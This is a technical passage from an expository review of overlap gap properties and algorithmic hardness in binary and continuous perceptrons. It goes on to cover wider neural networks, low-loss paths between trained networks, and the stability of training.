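Almost all solutions are isolated at every positive density, so isolation cannot explain why algorithms fail only above a certain density. In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) showed that an m-OGP comes much closer to explaining this. They focused on small κ, where the gap is largest between the highest density at which solutions exist and the highest at which algorithms find them.

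A count gives the right order. Take m solutions, any two of which differ in δn weights, with δ = κ²/2. On a given pattern, their sums consist of a common part and individual parts with standard deviation κ. Whatever the common part is, each sum lies between −κ and κ with probability at most 0.683. The expected number of such groups is therefore at most about

exp[n · (log 2 + (m − 1)h(δ) − 0.38 αm)],

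where 0.38 is −log 0.683. For large m the first term hardly matters, and the exponent is negative once α exceeds h(δ)/0.38, which is of order κ² log(1/κ) for small κ.

At κ = 0.01 the capacity is about 0.14, but this count rules out large enough groups of solutions above α ≈ 0.0014, a hundredth of the capacity. At α = 0.002, the groups must contain about 3,200 solutions for the count to rule them out. Gamarnik and colleagues prove that such groups are also ruled out for correlated instances, and deduce that stable algorithms cannot reliably find solutions at densities above order κ² log(1/κ).

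The best algorithm known in 2022, by Bansal and Spencer, reached densities of order κ², a factor of log(1/κ) below the limit from the m-OGP. Gamarnik and colleagues thought that a more intricate forbidden pattern might remove this factor from the limit. But Kızıldağ and Li (2026), in *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy*, report that stable algorithms now reach order κ² log(1/κ), which makes the m-OGP limit sharp up to a constant. The Bansal–Spencer algorithm is online, and online algorithms cannot exceed order κ². *Online Discrepancy for Sub-Exponential Product Distributions via Regularization* (2026) gives another online algorithm that attains this order.

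The existence of a large cluster, like isolation, is a poor criterion for whether algorithms can find solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that clusters with a diameter proportional to n exist at every density below capacity, including densities at which all stable algorithms fail. Where an overlap gap for pairs holds, it limits the diameter of these clusters.

### A precise description of the dense regions

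The exact limit for algorithms depends on a more specific structure than a large cluster. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) extended the branching OGP from spin glasses to perceptrons and determined what Lipschitz algorithms can achieve for any bounded, continuous scoring of the sums S_a(x). In their account, the "rare dense cluster" that an algorithm needs is a densely branching tree of solutions.

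Their formula for symmetric conditions again involves a random process. A typical sum evolves as Brownian motion whose step size is multiplied by a factor σ_t ≥ 0. With σ_t = 1 throughout, it ends as a standard normal number, as for weights chosen without looking at the patterns. To keep the sums between −κ and κ, the algorithm has to reduce σ_t, but only within the budget

E[(σ_t − 1)²] ≤ (E[w_t])²/α.

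Here w_t is the step size in a second process, which describes how a typical weight moves from 0 to ±1. The mean square of w_t must equal 1 at all times. If the weights could lie anywhere on a sphere, w_t could be 1 throughout, and the budget would be 1/α. For α below 1, σ_t could then be 0 throughout and every sum would end at zero, as expected, since one can solve fewer than n linear equations in n unknowns exactly. Binary weights force w_t to vary, which lowers its mean and leaves less of the budget. According to Kızıldağ and Li, these arguments determine the limit for Lipschitz algorithms in the symmetric perceptron at every fixed κ > 0.

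### Balancing matrices

Kızıldağ and Li find the same orders of magnitude in a problem where matrices replace the lists of numbers. Given N random symmetric d × d matrices A_i, whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d, the task is to choose signs x_i so that every eigenvalue of Σ x_i A_i has absolute value at most κ√N. With random signs, the largest absolute value is about 2√N. More matrices make the task easier, so the question is how large τ = N/d² has to be when κ is small.

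Maillard proved that suitable signs exist once τ exceeds about log(1/κ)/(2 log 2). Kızıldağ and Li proved that stable algorithms need τ of order 1/(κ² log(1/κ)) and online algorithms need order 1/κ², and they gave algorithms that attain both orders. The online algorithm picks each sign to minimise the sum of the squared entries and works for τ above about π/(4κ²). With 100 × 100 matrices and κ = 0.01, these leading-order formulas give thresholds of about 33,000 matrices for suitable signs to exist and 79 million for the online algorithm to work.

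The stable algorithm starts from random signs and repeats two steps. It first moves the signs to values between −1 and 1 by minimising a convex function that penalises both a large total and many expected changes of sign. It then rounds each value to a random sign whose average equals that value. The function has a single minimum that moves little when the matrices change, so the algorithm is stable. The lower bound for stable algorithms comes from an m-OGP.

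A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so the number of conditions per sign is about 1/(2τ). In these terms, the limits are of order κ² log(1/κ) for stable algorithms and κ² for online ones, as in the symmetric perceptron.

### Local entropy

Physicists use a different quantity, the local entropy, to predict where algorithms stop working. The local entropy at distance d from a reference vector x̄ is the logarithm of the number of solutions that differ from x̄ in dn weights, divided by n. A typical solution has no other solutions at small distances, so physicists look for the reference vector with the largest local entropy, which need not itself be a solution.

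If the largest local entropy rises steadily with d, some region contains solutions at every scale, and a search can move through it in small steps. This structure breaks down when, at some distances, no reference vector has exponentially many solutions around it. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, calculated that the breakdown occurs at a density between 0.77 and 0.78 for the ordinary perceptron (κ = 0). An earlier calculation with the replica method, the standard non-rigorous tool of spin-glass physics, gave nearly the same range. The best practical solvers stop finding solutions at a density of about 0.75 to 0.77.

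The agreement is striking, but it is between an approximate calculation and experiments on finite systems. Unlike an m-OGP, a breakdown of local entropy does not prove that any class of algorithms fails. The proven guarantees are also far lower.

Stojnic's method, random duality theory, estimates thresholds through a sequence of increasingly accurate approximations called levels. Calculating the capacity requires the parameters at each level to be in decreasing order. Stojnic found that dropping this requirement gives values close to where algorithms stop working. This resembles the step from OPT to ALG in Parisi's formula for spin glasses. Theorems connect the modified formula to algorithms for spin glasses, but the connection between random duality theory and algorithms for perceptrons is a conjecture.

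*Ultrametric OGP* tests the conjecture on the symmetric model with κ = 1. Gamarnik and colleagues had proved that an overlap gap for pairs starts at a density of at most 1.71, and one for triples at most 1.667. Larger groups of equidistant solutions eventually give weaker bounds. The 2026 paper excludes solutions arranged in a tree. One level of branching gives a bound of 1.6578, compared with 1.6576 from the third level of random duality theory. Two levels give 1.6219, compared with 1.6218 from the fourth. The overlaps and relative group sizes also agree closely. The tree bounds come from a rigorous counting argument that the paper evaluates numerically. It is not known why they match the results of random duality theory.

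| Model | Density α | What happens there | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, κ = 0 | 0.327 | best polynomial-time guarantee ends | theorem |
| | 0.75–0.77 | best solvers stop | experiments |
| | 0.775–0.776 | predicted limit of random duality theory | calculation, extrapolated |
| | 0.77–0.78 | local entropy breaks down | calculation |
| | 0.833 | solutions cease to exist | theorem |
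| Symmetric, κ = 1 | 1.58 | local entropy breaks down | calculation |
| | 1.59–1.60 | predicted limit of random duality theory | calculation, extrapolated |
| | 1.622 | gap for trees with two levels | counting bound, evaluated numerically |
| | 1.667 | gap for triples | theorem |
| | 1.71 | gap for pairs | theorem |
| | 1.816 | solutions cease to exist | theorem |

For κ = 1, the three methods still leave a small difference between 1.58 and 1.622. Stojnic conjectures that as the trees gain levels, the bound falls to the limit of random duality theory, and that efficient algorithms stop working at this limit.

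### Allowing some errors

Training in practice rarely requires every answer to be right. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* studies the ordinary perceptron with a Gibbs measure that multiplies the weight of x by e^(−β) for each error. Its results come from replica calculations and simulations, not proofs.

According to the calculation, the Gibbs measure still consists of isolated points at every positive temperature and every α > 0. This happens because the penalty is abrupt. Changing a small fraction δ of the neuron's weights moves a fraction of order √δ of the patterns across the boundary between right and wrong, and each of these patterns changes the Gibbs weight of x by a fixed factor.

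With a smoother penalty of s^γ for a wrong answer with sum −s, the isolation disappears at positive temperature for γ above 1/2. It can also disappear when no errors are permitted, if each exact solution is weighted by the product of S_a(x)^γ over all patterns, which favours solutions with sums well above zero. According to the calculation, typical solutions are then no longer isolated for γ above 1. This weighting does not change the set of solutions, so whether typical solutions are isolated depends on the measure used to pick them, whereas an overlap gap depends only on which solutions exist.

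The same study considers m copies of the neuron, with the same patterns and a fixed overlap between every two copies, to find out how errors affect the overlap gap. The gap begins at a higher density when a larger fraction of errors is permitted. Regions dense with weight vectors that make a small fraction of errors therefore exist at densities where the gap already blocks stable algorithms from finding exact solutions. A message-passing algorithm designed to find such regions did so in simulations.

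These imperfect weights can also be useful on new data. Suppose a hidden "teacher" with binary weights supplies the right answers. If the trained neuron has overlap r with the teacher, it gives a wrong answer on a new pattern with probability arccos(r)/π, or about 14% for r = 0.9. The message-passing algorithm found weights that made few errors on new patterns even in a range of densities where recovering the teacher and finding an error-free solution are both hard.

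## Larger neural networks and training in practice

The proofs for the binary perceptron depend on a single neuron, weights with only two values, and random answers. Physicists have studied one model with continuous weights and another with many neurons, but the answers to be memorised are still random in both.

### Continuous weights and a negative margin

Let the weights x be any vector of length √n, and require S_a(x) ≥ κ for each of αn random patterns, as in the binary model. If κ is zero or positive, the solutions form a convex region of the sphere, and algorithms find them at every density up to capacity. If κ is negative, physicists call the model the negative perceptron. Each pattern then rules out a cap smaller than half the sphere (6.7% of it at κ = −1.5), and the region outside many such caps is no longer convex. Physicists compare this region to the space left for a particle among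 spherical obstacles.

*Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) uses the replica method to calculate where solutions exist and which overlaps occur between typical solutions. For margins κ slightly below zero, the overlaps have no gap at any density of patterns per weight up to capacity. At more negative margins, a gap opens at high densities. For example, the overlaps have no gap at κ = −1.27 with 18 patterns per weight, but they have one at κ = −1.4 with 26.7. The simplest version of the calculation, which overestimates the capacity, gives about 25 patterns per weight at κ = −1.27 and 34 at κ = −1.4.

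El Alaoui and Sellke adapted Montanari's method for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and proved that the resulting algorithm finds solutions at every density up to capacity, provided that the overlaps of typical solutions have no gap. Where there is a gap, one can sometimes avoid it by solving a harder problem. For example, weights that satisfy 18 patterns per weight at margin −1.27 also satisfy any subset of those patterns at margin −1.4. One can therefore raise the margin or add made-up patterns until the gap disappears, and then run the algorithm. Annesi and colleagues infer that parts of the gap region can be solved this way. The OGP should therefore be absent there, since it concerns all pairs of solutions and not just typical ones.

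Gradient descent fails before reaching capacity even where typical solutions have no gap. At κ = −0.5, Annesi and colleagues ran it for up to two million steps on neurons with 1,000 to 4,000 weights. It stopped finding solutions at a density clearly below capacity, and its success rate dropped more sharply for larger neurons. El Alaoui and Sellke's algorithm has a guarantee at these densities, so gradient descent's failure does not show that the problem is hard.

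For binary weights with a large negative margin, *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) proves that an m-OGP holds at some densities below capacity and that stable algorithms therefore fail there.

### A wide network with two layers

The second model of Annesi and colleagues has K hidden neurons, each connected to its own group of n/K inputs. Each hidden neuron applies an activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs. The output neuron combines the K results with fixed signs and returns +1 or −1. Training changes only the n weights of the first layer. The calculation takes n to infinity first and then K, so the network is very wide but each hidden neuron still has many inputs.

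The table gives the calculated capacity, in patterns per weight, at zero margin for four common activation functions. ReLU, for example, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The columns differ in how many values the calculation allows the overlap of two typical solutions to take.

| Activation | One overlap | Two overlaps | Many overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
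| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

A single neuron with continuous weights has a capacity of 2, so the hidden layer raises capacity by at most about a third. Annesi and colleagues found the values in the last column by calculating how strongly the volume of solutions changes with a small change in the margin. This sensitivity grows like 1/(α_c − α) near the capacity α_c, so its inverse falls linearly to zero. The values are exact only if this unproved law and the replica method are correct.

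In simulations with 100 hidden ReLU neurons and up to 4,000 weights, gradient descent again stopped finding solutions before reaching capacity. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms would also fail before that point.

### Two inputs with the same output

Overlap gaps also occur in a search over a network's inputs. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, study a layer with n binary inputs, αn binary outputs and fixed random weights. The task is to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. The motivation is cryptography, which needs functions whose collisions are infeasible to find. In the general notation, R is the table of weights and a solution is a pair of inputs. The weights are not learned, so hardness here does not imply that training is hard.

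When a network has fewer outputs than inputs, collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than possible outputs. Collisions are easy to find if each output is the sign of a weighted sum. One can pick a random input, compute its output, and use message passing to look for another input with the same output. This works heuristically up to α = 1.1.

Benedetti and colleagues also give an online algorithm for any activation that is constant above some value κ. It gives the two inputs opposite signs in, say, the first 5% of positions and the same sign in every later position, so their overlap is 0.9. It chooses the later signs to push the weighted sums upwards. The outputs agree once all the sums exceed κ for both inputs. For small α, the method works if κ is below a constant times 1/√α.

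To block this method, they use an activation that switches between +1 and −1 at K random thresholds between −κ and κ, where K is odd. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) had already defined an m-OGP for collisions. Benedetti and colleagues prove such a gap for the new activation when κ exceeds a constant times 1/√α and K is large enough. The gap applies to collisions whose two inputs differ in a fixed fraction of positions. Any online algorithm then finds such a collision with probability at most 2^(−cαn), for some constant c > 0. They conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm fails at high enough densities below 1, but they have no bound for low-degree polynomials, message passing or lattice methods.

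### The argument that training should be hard

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists stochastic gradient descent among the stable algorithms that an OGP provably keeps away from near-optimal solutions. This is the standard way to train a network. It computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. To conclude that training a large network is hard, one needs four premises:

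1. The training data are random enough for the arguments that establish overlap gaps.
2. Weights with low training loss have an overlap gap, including weights for slightly different datasets.
3. Training is stable, so a small change in the data changes the final weights only a little.
4. The training loss to be reached is low enough for the gap to apply.

Gradient methods routinely reach very low training loss on networks with many more weights than examples. If all four premises were true, this training would fail, so at least one must be false for these networks.

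### Random answers and answers that follow a rule

The arguments for overlap gaps in perceptrons assume independent random patterns, whereas photographs and text have much more structure. Even a simple rule behind the answers changes where the gap starts. According to *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, the gap for the ordinary binary perceptron starts at about 0.784 patterns per weight when the answers are random, and at about 1.154 when a hidden teacher with binary weights supplies them. Both values come from an approximation that gives implausible results for large groups of solutions, so the true onset may be lower.

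With random answers, more patterns only make the task harder. With a teacher, the task eventually becomes easy again:

| Patterns per weight | Weights without training errors |
|---|---|
| below 1.154 | some lie in a dense region that algorithms reach |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | all are isolated, apart from one another and from the teacher |
| 1.249 to 1.492 | only the teacher's own weights remain, and stable algorithms do not find them |
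| above 1.492 | message passing recovers the teacher's weights |

### Many more weights than examples

Large networks also have far fewer examples per weight than the models in which researchers find overlap gaps. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 weights. The standard dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is less than 0.2 images per weight. Making every layer 32 times as wide multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000 and leaves about 0.0002 images per weight.

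However, *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* finds that a neuron whose activation oscillates fast enough has an overlap gap even at arbitrarily low densities. Ordinary activation functions do not oscillate this way.

No known theorem establishes an OGP for the weights of a large network trained on real data.

### Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons

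Overlap is a poor measure of similarity for networks with interchangeable neurons. If two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^2568 orderings, and most of them give weight vectors that are far apart.

For a wide network, this already rules out an overlap gap in the raw weights. Suppose a hidden layer has 1,000 neurons whose weight vectors have similar lengths and are almost orthogonal. Swapping two neurons lowers the layer's overlap with the original from 1 to about 0.998, and swapping 500 separate pairs lowers it to nearly 0. All the networks along the way have the same loss, so no interval of overlaps wider than about 0.002 can be empty. A meaningful gap would therefore need a distance that ignores the order of the neurons. The two-layer model of Annesi and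 colleagues avoids this problem because each hidden neuron has its own inputs.

### Low-loss paths between networks

Low-loss paths provide more general evidence against a gap. If a continuous path of low-loss weights joins two distant networks, the distance from the first network takes every value from zero to the distance between the two. A single such path therefore rules out an OGP for pairs at that loss over this range of distances. It does not rule out forbidden patterns of many solutions.

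In the negative perceptron, such paths can have a simple form. Annesi (2025), in *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models*, calculated the errors along the shortest paths on the sphere between solutions, for example with κ = −0.5 and one pattern per weight. The shortest path between two typical solutions passes through weights that violate some conditions. But solutions with a higher margin, such as −0.1, have error-free shortest paths to almost every other solution. Two typical solutions can therefore be connected through a high-margin solution, in a shape Annesi calls a star.

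In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) proved how the set of optimal weights changes with width in two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. At a certain critical width, only finitely many choices of weights are optimal. As the network gets wider, these points grow into larger sets and merge. All optimal weights form one connected set by the time there are more hidden neurons than training examples.

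*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) shows how a spare neuron can gradually replace another without changing the loss. On an input z, a ReLU neuron with input weight w and output weight u contributes u·max(0, wz). The construction multiplies both of these weights by √(1 − s) and gives an unused neuron the weights √s·w and √s·u, with s increasing from 0 to 1. The two neurons then contribute 1 − s and s times the original amount, so the total is unchanged. The sum of the squared weights, and hence the penalty, is also unchanged.

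For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. first constructed low-loss paths between independently trained networks at scale. These paths are curved. A straight line between two trained networks usually crosses a barrier, where the loss is higher than at the ends, although *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the barrier often disappears after accounting for symmetries.

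A barrier on the straight line between two solutions does not imply an overlap gap. For example, a network with weights a and b that multiplies its input by ab computes the same function at (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). At their midpoint, the output is about 25.5 times as large, but the curve of points (c, 1/c) from c = 1 to c = 100 connects them and computes the same function throughout. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in larger networks with the same rescaling symmetry, the barrier on a straight line can be arbitrarily high.

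Averaging the weights of very wide networks can work without first aligning their neurons. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of pairs of independently trained networks and compared the accuracy of each average with that of the originals.

| Network and data | Width multiplier | Accuracy lost, no alignment | Accuracy lost, neurons aligned |
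|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 16 | 0.5 points | none |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Averaging the weights of two networks with L layers shrinks the output to about 2^(1−L) times the mean of their outputs, which is one eighth for four layers. The predicted class stays the same, but the loss rises. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs before measuring the loss, and the barrier on test data fell almost to zero. Multiplying the weights of the last layer has the same effect, so the result still describes a continuous low-loss path, although a slightly curved one.

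Transformers, the networks behind language models, have symmetries besides the order of their neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these to reduce barriers, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies similar alignments to much larger models that other researchers trained independently.

### Whether training is stable

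An overlap-gap argument requires stability in the weights, whereas learning theory often measures stability in the loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) distinguishes uniform stability, which limits how much the loss can change when one training example changes, from model stability, which limits the average distance between the resulting weights. A uniformly stable training method could still jump between distant weights with equal losses. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that stability analysis has had limited success with deep networks, and that existing analyses of stochastic gradient descent on non-convex objectives have significant limitations.

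Experiments suggest that training from random initial weights is very sensitive to small changes in the weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, made two copies of the network at a chosen point in training, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies with identical batches and the same random choices.

At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their typical initial size was enough to produce a large barrier between the final networks. Even changing a single weight had this effect. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of the training time, and after half the training time it took a change of about 10% of the typical initial size to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, so the two networks had probably learned different functions.

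These experiments changed the weights rather than the data, but replacing a training example should have a similar effect if the example is first used early in training, because it slightly changes the weights at that step. The experiments therefore count against the stability premise. They do not refute it, because the theorems require a Lipschitz bound that does not grow with the size of the problem, and measurements on one network cannot show whether such a bound exists. Kwok and colleagues also found that a wider, shallower network with a slower start to training was more stable, but it still had barriers when the weights were changed earliest in training.

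Fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained network, was generally more stable than training from scratch. But more initial training did not always help. For a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a text answers a question, the barriers were largest after the longest initial training, which was two million steps.

### How low the loss has to be

Training often stops above the lowest possible loss. Large language models are so expensive to train that the best use of a fixed computing budget is generally to stop before the loss has converged. An overlap gap among weights with a lower loss than training reaches would not affect such training.

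In the binary perceptron, permitting some errors moves the overlap gap to higher densities. The simulations in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* show a similar shift for message passing. On neurons with 8,000 weights and random answers, the density at which its success rate dropped sharply was higher when more errors were permitted.

### Fitting the data and predicting new answers

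Success in training does not guarantee good predictions. A network that has memorised random answers is wrong on half of all new patterns. When a teacher supplies the answers, even a network that makes some training errors can predict well.

*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* calculates how well weight vectors from different regions predict, for 1.3 patterns per weight. Weight vectors in groups where every pair has the same fixed overlap make fewer errors on new patterns than typical samples from the Gibbs measure at the same temperature. Their predictions are best at an intermediate overlap. If the overlap is too low, the group does not identify a dense region, and if it is close to 1, the members are nearly as isolated as typical samples. Raising the temperature permits more training errors but makes the predictions only gradually worse.
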